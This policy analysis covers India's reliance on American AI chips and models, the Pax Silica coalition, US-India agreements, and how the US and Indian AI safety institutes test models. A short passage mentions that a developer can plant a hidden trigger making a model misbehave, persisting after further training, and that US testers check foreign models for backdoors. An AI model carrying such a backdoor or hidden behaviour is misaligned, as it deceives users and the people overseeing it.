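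The economists call this a stress test rather than a forecast, and the result depends partly on their assumption that GPU deliveries are slow and uncertain. It still shows a weakness in the compute policy, because subsidies can make GPUs cheaper to rent but cannot ensure that foreign suppliers deliver them.

Indian officials want to buy foreign technology from more than one source. Krishnan told CSIS that India should not become too dependent on "any one geography". So far, India has diversified more between companies than between countries. Its shared computing pool includes GPUs and 1,050 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, but the leading designers of both are American, so a single U.S. export rule could cover them all.

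Their second answer is to run small models on local hardware, which reduces the need for advanced chips. This is more convincing because it works with equipment India already has or can easily buy. It also fits the application-first policy, but it doesn't help users who need a frontier model.

Officials also want India to make its own AI hardware. Krishnan has called Indian AI accelerator chips a priority, and Vaishnaw has discussed making small Nvidia computers in India, according to Zee Business' *India plans sovereign GPUs as Ashwini Vaishnaw discusses local AI hardware manufacturing*. The article calls such hardware "sovereign GPUs", but a computer assembled in India around an Nvidia chip would still depend on Nvidia. India would have to import chips for perhaps five years, according to an assessment that Business Today (2026) quoted in June.

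India can therefore keep control of systems that it already runs on its own hardware, even if the chips are imported. The secure cluster could protect defence and other core services in this way, but a bank that uses an American model through an American cloud service does not have this protection.

Growth is harder to protect. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau put India's data centre capacity at about 0.96 gigawatts and projected 9.2 gigawatts by 2030. If the five-year estimate is right, India will have to fill most of the new data centres with imported chips.

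## Views outside government: closer integration or more self-reliance

Analysts outside government mostly agree that India will import its most advanced chips for years, but they disagree about what it should do in the meantime. Supporters of integration want the United States and India to build their AI industries together, because each has what the other lacks. Supporters of self-reliance want India to own enough of its technology to cope if any country or company cuts off its access.

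### The case for integration

The most detailed plan is the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, which the think tank ORF America wrote with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and published in February 2026. Despite its title, it is a list of 18 recommendations, not an agreement between governments. It came out of four days of meetings in Washington and Delhi with more than 120 experts. Contributors included people from AMD, Microsoft Research India and Tata Consultancy Services, and staff from the U.S. embassy and MeitY's summit team. The Compact is therefore a good guide to what technology companies want from both governments, but some of those companies would profit from the integration it recommends.

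The two think tanks reason that the United States has frontier research, chip designs and compute, while India has engineers, data, a growing market and experience running digital services for a whole population. They conclude that cooperation would make both countries more autonomous, because each could fill its own gaps.

| Area | Main proposal | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Real-time exchange of warnings about AI-related attacks, and common ways to report incidents | U.S. Cyber Command, India's Defence Cyber Agency and civilian cyber agencies |
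| Defence | Joint research, and trials of AI in shared military exercises | U.S. Department of War and India's Ministry of Defence |
| Infrastructure | A joint programme to offer American and Indian technology together, in India and elsewhere | U.S. Commerce Department and MeitY |
| Used chips | Exports of American GPUs that are three to five years old | American companies, with rules from an Indian working group |
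| Finance | Shared lending and protection against risk for AI infrastructure | U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, both countries' export-import banks and an Indian state-backed fund |
| Approvals | One channel for land, water, power and construction permits, with a fast track for trusted American partners | Invest India and India's industry department, with the states |

The defence proposals would be the hardest for India to back out of. The two militaries would begin with trials and exercises and eventually use AI together in standing operations, including for targeting and command. An army that has planned its operations around American systems would find it much harder to change suppliers than a company, which can do so in months.

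The Compact would give Indian companies more on infrastructure than the American AI Exports Program does, by including their technology in packages for other countries as well as for India. Its chipmaking plan is less favorable to India, because the United States would keep its lead in advanced design and equipment. India would expand in packaging, testing, materials and older generations of chips, while seeking a larger part in design.

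The proposal on used chips could help India at low cost. American data centres replace GPUs such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 when newer ones make them uneconomic, but the old chips can still run small models for schools or farms. However, older chips do less work for the same electricity, a drawback in a country where power is already an obstacle.

Easier loans and faster permits would help Indian operators build, but in the finance ministry's simulation, easier finance only meant that they faced the GPU shortage sooner. The Compact would ease that shortage with more American supply but does not guarantee that the supply would continue. Its closest provision to a guarantee is a call for "joint equipment access commitments" between companies that develop new chip technology together.

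The Compact also proposes a standing AI Standards Council. NIST and the Bureau of Indian Standards would set annual priorities, such as common methods for testing safety and cybersecurity, and work towards accepting each other's checks on organisations that deploy AI. A company could then sell a medical tool in both countries without paying for the same tests twice. Rohan Sharma, in *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure*, suggests a jointly staffed council that also includes MeitY, and shared facilities for testing high-risk systems. Sharma, a U.S. delegate to the international committee on AI standards, acknowledges that such facilities would have to reconcile Washington's full-stack exports with India's wish for independence.

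Disputes over export controls and market access need a different forum. In *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, written for ORF America in the week of the June 2026 suspension of American models, Jaishankar and Bean propose reviving a high-technology dialogue between the two governments to cover digital trade, export controls and cyber incident reporting. India would send some combination of six ministries and the Prime Minister's Office. The American side would include the State and Commerce departments, the White House, the civilian cybersecurity agency and, on some issues, the Department of War.

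Jaishankar and Bean want so many offices involved because Indian ministries issue rules that sometimes conflict, and slow import approvals make countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam more attractive to investors. The dialogue would also work out what India's sovereignty rules require of foreign companies. Jaishankar and Bean point out that even the United States depends on others for chip manufacturing, talent and data, so a strict demand for local content could disrupt the supply chains India wants to join.

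The Hudson Institute's Bill Drexel went further in *How AI Can Repair US-India Relations*, published in December 2025. He argued that two older supports of the relationship, skilled Indian immigration and the movement of cheap manufacturing to Asia, had become shaky, and that AI could replace them because the two countries' needs fit together. India cannot afford to train frontier models on its own, but its engineers could adapt American ones for many uses if they had enough compute. The IndiaAI Mission had acquired 38,000 GPUs, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. American cloud companies, with about 70 percent of the world market, could supply the compute India lacks.

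Drexel also sees a joint opportunity in developing countries, where Chinese companies have built much of the digital infrastructure. The United States struggles to match their prices. India has experience building cheaply at scale, and its public payments system handles more than 20 billion transactions a month.

Drexel's own account of U.S.-Indian relations weakens the claim that AI can repair them. The two countries began an AI initiative in 2021 and followed it with iCET and TRUST, yet relations broke down about two months after TRUST began. Jaishankar and Bean observe that technology cooperation has continued despite friction elsewhere, which suggests that it can survive disputes but is not evidence that it can resolve them.

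### The case for self-reliance

Konark Bhandari's *Build, Not Buy*, written for Carnegie India, is the best 2026 statement of the opposing case. Bhandari argues that Indian AI policy depends on the largely unexamined assumption that foreign chips and models will remain available. Most of the government's recent AI papers treat compute as something to buy, not make.

Bhandari doubts that access will last, for two main reasons. A later administration could bring back the Biden-era cap on chip imports, and access to the most capable models was restricted in 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it limited access to about forty organisations because the model was so good at finding ways to attack software. None were Indian; thirty-nine were American and the other was Britain's AI safety institute. The suspension followed in June. Bhandari concludes that a large market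 does not earn India special treatment.

The IndiaAI Mission easily passed its original target of 10,000 GPUs, but Bhandari writes that "compute purchased is not the same as capability built". Even with the subsidies, India as a whole pays the world price for GPUs, plus the cost of any tariffs or shortages.

Bhandari wants India to find a problem that other countries need solved, as ASML did, rather than make everything itself. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, was a distant third behind Nikon and Canon in the 1990s and could not make its own lenses. It worked with the lens maker Zeiss, formed a European research consortium in 1998 and later worked with Intel, which did not want to depend on a single supplier. ASML is now the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. For India, Bhandari suggests advanced packaging, which places memory and processors close together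 so that data moves between them faster.

This is in effect an argument for mutual dependence. ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, but those suppliers and ASML's customers also need it. India would be safer if cutting it off also hurt the country that did so. The weakness is that ASML is a single success, which cannot show how often such bets fail. India would also need the same protection while it waited for results.

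Rajeev Srinivasan, in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026), sets a nearer goal, which is for India to own enough of each layer of AI that no decision in Washington, Beijing or a Silicon Valley boardroom could shut down an Indian hospital, farm advisory service or court system. Srinivasan adds that a price rise, a change of licence or a collapse in AI investment could also interrupt a service, and wants India to have at least two credible models of its own and tested fallback systems for critical services by 2030.

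Sameer Patil, of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, applies the same reasoning to China. In *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite*, he told Nikkei Asia that dependence on foreign technology, "whether American or Chinese", is a concern because access can end overnight. His institution's American affiliate, ORF America, co-wrote the Compact, so people at affiliated think tanks disagree on this question.

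Indian industry is divided too. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, has promoted India as the world's "use-case capital", where companies find practical applications for AI. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, which develops Indian models, has warned of "technological colonisation", according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026). Each position suits the speaker's business, since Infosys sells services that can use any company's models, while Sarvam needs customers for its own.

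### The middle position: American chips, Indian models and tests

Many Indian researchers would rely on the United States for chips but not for everything else. The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, argues in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) that American hardware is the best available, and that India will not use Huawei's AI chips because it considers dependence on Chinese hardware a security risk. Models are easier to separate from their country of origin, since an open-weight Chinese model can run on American GPUs in an Indian data centre. India therefore benefits when several countries compete to supply models, because a supplier without competitors has less reason to offer reliable access.

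The Takshashila Institution recommends that India:

- use its membership of Pax Silica to negotiate guaranteed access to compute and models;
- fund open-source software that lets programs move between different makers' chips, which would reduce India's reliance on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform;
- use American, Chinese and Indian models for different jobs, and resist pressure to join a coalition that restricts open-weight releases.

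India would adapt reliable open-weight models for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and run them on systems it controls. The institution rules out Chinese models for these uses. A developer can train a model to misbehave when it receives a hidden signal, and that behaviour can persist after the user trains the model further.

An Indian bank could divide its work in a similar way, according to Basis Point Insight's *What Silicon Valley's Open-Weight AI Push Means for India*. The bank would process account data with an American open-weight model in its own data centre, answer routine questions in Hindi or Tamil with an Indian model, and limit its use of a frontier model. Most of the bank's services would continue if an American company closed its account.

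India cannot rely on Chinese models permanently either. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), the Takshashila Institution expects Beijing to restrict its best models gradually, for example by letting companies publish the weights only after a delay. The institution recommends that India pursue *atmashakti*, or strength in a few chosen areas, such as applications, data and the design of chips that run models on local devices.

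India would also need to test the foreign models it uses. In Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), Lalitagauri Kulkarni wants Indian institutions to be able to judge when a frontier model is safe enough for Indian conditions. Bhandari thinks such expertise might also have earned India early access to Mythos. The British institute's place on the list supports this, but one company's decision is thin evidence. Jaishankar and Bean report that India was also among the first countries to gain access when Anthropic widened it in early June, although the suspension soon followed.

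### What the disagreement depends on

**How reliable Washington is.** Supporters of integration think better coordination can reduce the problem of sudden changes in American policy. Jaishankar and Bean acknowledge that the June suspension raised doubts about American reliability, but still recommend more talks. Bhandari expects the risk to outlast any one administration, and notes that even the repeal of the import cap may be incomplete. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the repeal was a rule, so the administration must submit it to Congress before it can formally take effect.

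Rohit Yadav, in *The fable lesson* (2026), thinks India can use its market to secure better treatment, since the market is too important for any global AI company to ignore. That gives India influence over companies, but less over the U.S. government. India is reportedly the second-largest source of revenue for Anthropic's Claude, according to *India Must Build AI Choice, Not AI Dependence* (India's World), but Anthropic still suspended its models after the U.S. government's order.

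**How fast India can build alternatives.** *The Sovereignty Mirage*, an article in Rising Kashmir, predicts that India will need American compute, models and cloud services for at least another decade. Srinivasan's target of two Indian models by 2030 fits that forecast, because the models could run on imported chips. The target also looks achievable, since Sarvam released an open-weight model with 105 billion parameters in March 2026. The Takshashila Institution calls it the first Indian model of that size trained from scratch, though it does not match frontier models. Indian GPUs will take much longer to develop. In the meantime, *The Sovereignty Mirage* recommends a reserve of compute, planned on the assumption that American providers may have to stop serving critical Indian users within five years.

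**Cost of the alternatives.** The IndiaAI Mission has about $1.2 billion for five years, while Alphabet alone invested $91 billion in 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026). Alphabet's investment, which also covers its other businesses, was about 380 times the mission's average annual budget. After the suspension, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported proposals for an Indian fund of $5 billion a year. This would be about 20 times the mission's average annual budget, but less than 6% of Alphabet's 2025 investment.

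In *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (ThePrint, 2026), Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta say India cannot afford a frontier AI laboratory on its own. They propose sharing the cost among middle-sized economies, with compute in Taiwan and South Korea, energy from the Gulf, research in Europe, and much of the data and talent from India. The members would have to agree on who pays, who gets the compute first and who can refuse access, so the coalition could create new dependencies.

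Small models are much cheaper. Basis Point Insight puts the price of Sarvam's large model at about 4 rupees per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and 16 rupees per million output tokens. At those prices, a bank could answer a million customer questions, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, for about 12,000 rupees. India can afford alternatives for such routine work now, but replacing frontier models would cost far more than its government has committed.

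## What the two governments have signed

India's existing agreements give its researchers little basis for seeking guaranteed access to American compute and models. Since 2023, India and the United States have launched two technology cooperation programmes, iCET and TRUST. In 2026 they signed four texts on AI and its supply chains, one bilateral and three with other governments.

None of these is a treaty. A treaty creates duties under international law, usually by stating what each party "shall" do. Joint statements and declarations record what governments believe and intend, so a country that ignores one faces political consequences at most. The wording therefore matters less than whether anyone later provided money and whether anything now works.

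### iCET

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced iCET in May 2022, eight months before their national security advisers launched it. After each round of talks, officials published a list of agreed projects. The first list covered defence, chips, space, telecoms and scientific exchange. In that list, the two governments also promised common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI systems, and AI research partnerships between the U.S. National Science Foundation and Indian agencies.

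The two governments also signed a memorandum of understanding on chip supply chains in March 2023. Three months later, during Modi's state visit to Washington, Micron announced its Gujarat packaging plant. The plant is the clearest result of the iCET years, although Micron and Indian subsidies funded it and American officials mainly contributed diplomatic attention. Cooperation in space also continued after the programme ended, and an Indian astronaut flew to the International Space Station in June 2025.

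The results on AI were more limited, as Carnegie India's essays on TRUST concluded. iCET also did not protect India from the Biden administration's cap on GPU imports. The officials who ran iCET could agree on joint research, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rules on chips.

### TRUST and its roadmap

President Trump and Prime Minister Modi launched TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology") in a joint statement on February 13, 2025. The programme covers much the same fields as iCET. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* notes that the statement also mentioned deeper cooperation in the Mineral Security Partnership, a Biden-era group of 14 countries and the EU.

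TRUST's main promise on AI was a roadmap for building large "U.S.-origin" AI infrastructure in India. The two governments would work with companies to identify what stood in the way of financing, building, powering and connecting it, set milestones, and present the result by the end of 2025. The promise was unusually specific, but the governments do not appear to have published the roadmap. Their trade dispute in 2025 probably made the work harder.

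A company that wants to fill an Indian data centre with American GPUs needs land, electricity, import approvals and perhaps a U.S. export licence, and the offices responsible answer to different ministers in two countries. The missing roadmap could have set out which office would fix which problem, and by when. ORF America, a think tank with no authority over ministries, has published what amount to unofficial substitutes in the Compact and in Jaishankar and Bean's proposal for a high-technology dialogue.

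TRUST has not formally ended. In June 2026 Helberg said American and Indian officials had just discussed it, according to India Gazette's *Excited to partner India*. He told IANS that week that the two administrations "have announced their collaboration" on TRUST, a modest claim for a programme that was then 16 months old.

### Two agreements in one day

The United States launched Pax Silica on December 12, 2025 without India. A senior State Department official called India a "highly strategic potential partner" and said the two governments were talking almost daily about economic security, according to India Weekly's *US calls India a key future partner*. India joined on February 20, 2026, during the AI Impact Summit. In a 2026 brief for the Singapore research institute ISAS, C. Raja Mohan argued that Washington had come to see India as indispensable because of its engineers, data and market.

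India signed the same short *Pax Silica Declaration* as the other members. It lists the parts of the supply chain on which they hope to cooperate, from minerals and energy to chips, data networks and frontier models. Most of its sentences begin with phrases such as "we recognize", "we believe" and "we support". It sets no deadlines and provides no budget, staff or procedure for settling disputes.

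The members come closest to promising access when they state that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This commits them only to trying, and the text does not define a trusted partner or explain who decides. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refused a licence for GPUs going to India, Indian officials could quote this sentence in a complaint but could not enforce it.

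Another sentence calls for "reducing excessive dependencies" without naming a country. American officials usually have China in mind, but an Indian official could apply the phrase to American cloud services. The passages on overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices" point more clearly to China, since these are the standard Western complaints about its industrial policy. The members also support helping to enforce each other's policies on sensitive technology. For India, that could mean helping American investigators find out whether someone had diverted restricted chips to another country.

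A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) notes that the declaration mentions semiconductors only once and AI repeatedly. It describes Pax Silica as apparently the front end of a U.S. effort to spread American AI technology and contain China's. It predicted that Indian officials would welcome this because the Biden administration had restricted India's access to chips. But the Trump administration announced the repeal of that restriction nine months before India signed, so India did not need to join Pax Silica to escape it. The declaration's wording gives little reason to think that membership would protect India from the next restriction.

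On the same day, the two governments issued a joint statement on a U.S.-India AI Opportunity Partnership as a bilateral addendum to the declaration. According to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*, they rejected the "paralysis of fear" and pledged to align their regulatory systems, strengthen chip and energy supply chains, and encourage private innovation.

The pledge on regulation could matter most. If India adopted its finance ministry's proposals for large users of Indian data, American companies and officials could argue that India was moving away from the partnership. The statement is not binding, so India could still adopt them.

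At the signing ceremony, Helberg called the declaration "not merely an agreement on paper", according to Hindustan Times' *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026). The first follow-up was still mostly talk. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, met Helberg in Washington in April, and the Indian embassy said they agreed to "take forward cooperation" on AI and critical minerals, according to Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica* (2026).

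### The June 2026 summit

The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on June 25 and 26. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) that governments of 35 countries and regions signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership there. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported that India was one of them.

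Countries could sign this statement without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The coalition had 24 member countries by then, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Its newest members included Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Panama.

The signatories supported regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy and critical minerals, and cooperation on trusted chip supply chains. They also said they would widen access to compute and data centres and make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. Middle East AI News adds that they agreed to explore exporting AI systems together. Joint exports could help Indian developers sell models abroad, where the American AI Exports Program gives them little room.

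The June statement has almost the same name as the one India signed with the United States in February and covers many of the same subjects. Within four months, Washington was offering something similar to any friendly government that came to the summit, so India's bilateral partnership looks less like special treatment than it did at first.

The only new public money reported from the summit was $50 million in American foreign assistance, which Helberg dedicated to a shipping platform called Pax Pass. Trusted companies would apply for approval in advance, and the platform would verify their cargo, use AI to assess the risk of each shipment, and speed approved goods through. The platform would begin in Panama, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

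India would gain little from this at first, because chips travelling from Taiwan or South Korea to India do not need to pass through Panama. The platform would be more useful to India if the members extended it to Asian ports and airports. The sum is also small, at less than 2 percent of the cost of Micron's plant in Gujarat.

Helberg also announced Foundry School, a training scheme for engineers and managers in advanced manufacturing. The State Department signed a memorandum of understanding with Stanford University. Stanford will begin with seminars and help write a curriculum that institutions in member countries can adopt. India has few people who have run a fab, so the school could help if Indian universities take part. The summit also promoted an economic security zone in the Philippines, which Helberg hoped would be the first of several, but he did not announce one for India.

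**India's status.** After the summit, Helberg told IANS that both countries had "the exact same concerns" about fragile supply chains. His description of India as a potential "comprehensive partner" was complimentary but cautious. India had joined the coalition since December, when it was a potential partner, but in June its comprehensive partnership was still only a possibility.

The summit took place in the same month as the suspension of American models, and Pax Silica members were not exempt from the suspension. A State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was based on that understanding. Helberg was urging governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MeitY's Krishnan, who met Helberg on the eve of the summit, was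 asking Washington for an assurance against abrupt cut-offs.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, Helberg gathered a smaller group of Pax Silica members in San Francisco. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, India, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The signatories made up fewer than half of the coalition's members and included India, which was not part of Pax Silica when Washington launched it less than a year earlier.

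The declaration concerns what American officials now call "Super Intelligence (SI)" supply chains. Its main addition to the earlier texts is a shared description of what the signatories want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department press release, describes two kinds of asset:

| Kind of asset | What it includes | Why the signatories want to protect it |
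|---|---|---|
| Sensitive technologies | Goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities | A hostile actor that obtained them could gain a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage |
| Critical infrastructure | Ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms | Disruption, hostile control or leaked data could seriously harm the economy or essential services |

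The design files for an advanced GPU would fall under sensitive technologies, and the power lines that feed an Indian data centre would fall under critical infrastructure. The second category takes the coalition's work well beyond export controls and could lead to discussions about who supplies cranes to Indian ports or equipment to Indian telephone networks. India already restricts some suppliers for its own reasons, but it has not previously done so as part of a shared effort with Washington's other partners on AI.

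The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies. Each government would still apply its own laws, so the declaration does not extend American export law or give the group power over an Indian port. The signatories describe themselves as "aligned partners" in the closing passage. The phrase is striking for India, given its commitment to strategic autonomy, although Indian officials can reply that the declaration is not binding.

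The accompanying announcement proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of SI in major economic sectors;
- supply chain cooperation, from raw inputs to finished systems;
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security;
- the security and resilience of SI.

The groups could give Indian officials a regular place to raise problems such as a delayed shipment or an unclear licence rule, and American officials a place to object to Indian regulation. Which happens more often will depend on who attends, especially whether the Bureau of Industry and Security sends anyone.

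The declaration gives India no automatic access to controlled technology, no investment and no manufacturing contract, according to *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), from the Indian business newsletter Makhana Mornings. The declaration doesn't name China or list prohibited suppliers. These omissions make it easier for India and other countries with large Chinese trade to sign, but the aim of competing with China is still clear. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) presents the agreement in that context, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the whole coalition as an attempt to compete with China on the supply chains AI depends on.

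The declaration settles little about access to chips. Qatar and Singapore both signed it, but in November Qatar secured its separate chip agreement while Singapore came under the new American licence rule. If India wants secure supplies of GPUs, a negotiated agreement like Qatar's would help more than another joint declaration.

### Is Pax Silica too weak?

Critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and have questioned the absence of Canada and Mexico. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports these criticisms but still considers Pax Silica the best-placed grouping of its kind.

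Helberg defends Pax Silica as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", in which trusted partners can try ideas together and expand the ones that work. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the June summit that no single country has every link in the supply chain, and called this a strength because the members can combine what they have.

The coalition's loose form has helped it grow. It reached 24 member countries just over six months after its launch, which would have been very unlikely if each parliament had needed to ratify a treaty. The loose form also suits India, which could join without giving up strategic autonomy. But the United States keeps the same freedom. India cannot easily insist on a binding American promise of supply while refusing binding commitments of its own, and it will probably have to offer something in return for one.

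The United Arab Emirates has already made such an offer. In February its largest AI company, G42, proposed a system that would continuously show where its advanced American chips were, who controlled them and what they were doing. Cryptographic records would replace periodic audits, and other Pax Silica countries could copy the system, according to Middle East AI News. This would address Washington's fear that chips will reach China through a partner. India could make a similar offer for some commercial data centres, but would find such monitoring much harder to accept for its secure cluster.

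The charge that Pax Silica lacks focus is harder to answer, because its activities so far range from a shipping platform in Panama to a Stanford curriculum, and other groups already work on some of the same problems. ORF America wants the U.S. government to connect Pax Silica to existing efforts, including the Minerals Security Partnership, the minerals work of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) and the State Department's technology security fund under the CHIPS Act. That would bring in experienced staff and, in some cases, existing budgets. It would also reduce the risk that each administration renames technology cooperation and starts again, as happened when TRUST replaced iCET.

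### Pledges, money and working projects

If Pax Silica is an action platform, it is fairer to judge it by its projects than by the wording of its declarations. Most of the projects are still at an early stage, and the one with dedicated American funding starts outside India.

| Project | Origin | Public money announced | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure roadmap for India | TRUST, February 2025 | None | Due by the end of 2025; apparently unpublished |
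| Joint exports of AI systems | June 2026 statement | None | Signatories agreed to explore it |
| Pax Pass | June 2026 summit | $50 million from the United States | Planned, starting in Panama |
| Foundry School | June 2026 summit | No amount given | Memorandum signed with Stanford; seminars planned first |
| Five working groups | November 2026 declaration | None | Proposed |

Companies carry out most of the cooperation already under way in India, such as Micron's plant and the American cloud companies' data centres. Government agreements may have made these investments more attractive by showing that both leaders supported them, but the agreements did not supply most of the money. Companies can also continue this work when diplomacy stalls, as they did in 2025.

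The two governments could agree on something more specific during Helberg's December visit to India. Free Press Journal also lists advanced manufacturing on the agenda. India would benefit most from a published roadmap with named officials and dates, and a written procedure for American decisions that could interrupt India's supply of chips or models.

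## Can the two safety institutes test AI together?

The American and Indian institutes could probably test an open-weight model together now, since anyone can download one. Testing an unreleased American model would be much harder, because the American institute, CAISI, gets early access through agreements with American companies, and part of the testing is classified. India has 13 research projects on safe AI, but in October 2026 it still had not formally set up the institute that should lead them.

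| | CAISSI | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive-branch creation inside NIST, with no law of its own | Part of the IndiaAI Mission, with no law of its own |
| Money | $10 million a year | About $2.4 million over five years for all the mission's safety work, in the original budget |
| Staff | A small central team under an acting director | Mostly researchers at universities and other partners |
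| Structure | One centre in a standards agency | A hub that coordinates projects elsewhere |
| Unreleased models | Agreements with five American developers | No announced agreement |
| Main subjects | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, Indian languages |
| Publications | Guidance, and assessments of Chinese models | Research tools, but no widely used safety test |
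| Independence | Under the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Under MeitY, which also funds Indian models |

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the U.S. AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction and housed it in NIST. Congress never passed a law establishing the institute, so each administration has been able to change its work without asking Congress.

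Under Biden, the U.S. institute focused on the risks of advanced models. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was its head of AI safety, and its staff drafted guidance to help developers measure and reduce risks, according to NIST. In December 2024, it joined the British institute in a pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 model.

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre stayed in NIST and continued testing, but NIST now tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and to assess whether the AI systems of America's adversaries contain backdoors or other hidden behaviour. It also studies the adoption of foreign systems, which is relevant to India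 because some Indian companies use Chinese open-weight models.

CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, but its job changed little. NIST (2025) had described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, and the current description is almost identical, with "SI" in place of "AI". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that President Trump wanted the new term because he thought "artificial" did not describe the technology accurately.

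Changes of leadership have probably been more disruptive. In April 2026 the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher as director and reversed the decision within days. The next director resigned after a few months. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and the director of NIST was filling in. An Indian official who wanted to arrange a joint test in 2026 would have had to start again with each new director.

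### How CAISSI gets models before release

CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers, who give its staff access to nearly finished models. The staff test the models for dangerous abilities before release, so the developers can learn about problems while they still have time to fix them.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

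The companies have good reasons to take part, because government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a private laboratory may not, and a company that has cooperated is in a better position if something goes wrong. But the companies can decide how much to show. A test of an early version may miss abilities the developer adds later, and a tester who sees only the finished product cannot tell how well the model would perform without its safeguards.

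American officials have not announced any arrangement to share their access to unreleased models with India. Each developer would probably have to agree, because an unreleased model is one of its most valuable secrets.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave this testing a larger role in national security. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. Government testers then run classified benchmarks, which CAISI works on with the National Security Agency (NSA), the U.S. agency that handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks.

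Keeping a benchmark classified lets officials include real weaknesses in government systems and prevents developers from training their models on the answers. But outsiders cannot check whether the tasks were fair or the scoring was right. Classification is also a practical barrier for India, because Indian researchers cannot see the tasks and the American testers may not be able to tell them much about the results.

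Thirty days is long enough for automated tests, which computers can run thousands of times, but short for an "uplift" study. These studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Researchers have to recruit volunteers, divide them into groups with and without the model, and give them time to work. CAISSI is still developing its methods for such studies. It published a draft on November 24, and the public can comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

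Officials finished a voluntary framework for the testing in August. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released it, and no public version appears to have followed. Without it, a foreign government cannot tell which models officials want to test, what happens when a model does badly, or whether a partner institute could take part. Indian officials may have learned more in private, but Indian companies and researchers have little information to plan with.

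The administration has also relied on voluntary measures elsewhere. In September, Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a safety pact called the White House Accord. According to the Associated Press, his administration has not explained how it will check that they do. The government can restrict models in other ways, and in June it forced the suspension of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, but CAISSI does not have those powers.

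### Has CAISSI stopped publishing?

CAISI still publishes some of its work, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems were no longer public. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, on September 17 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, CAISI and two other agencies published guidance on accidents during AI testing. The draft on uplift came out after the Associated Press article.

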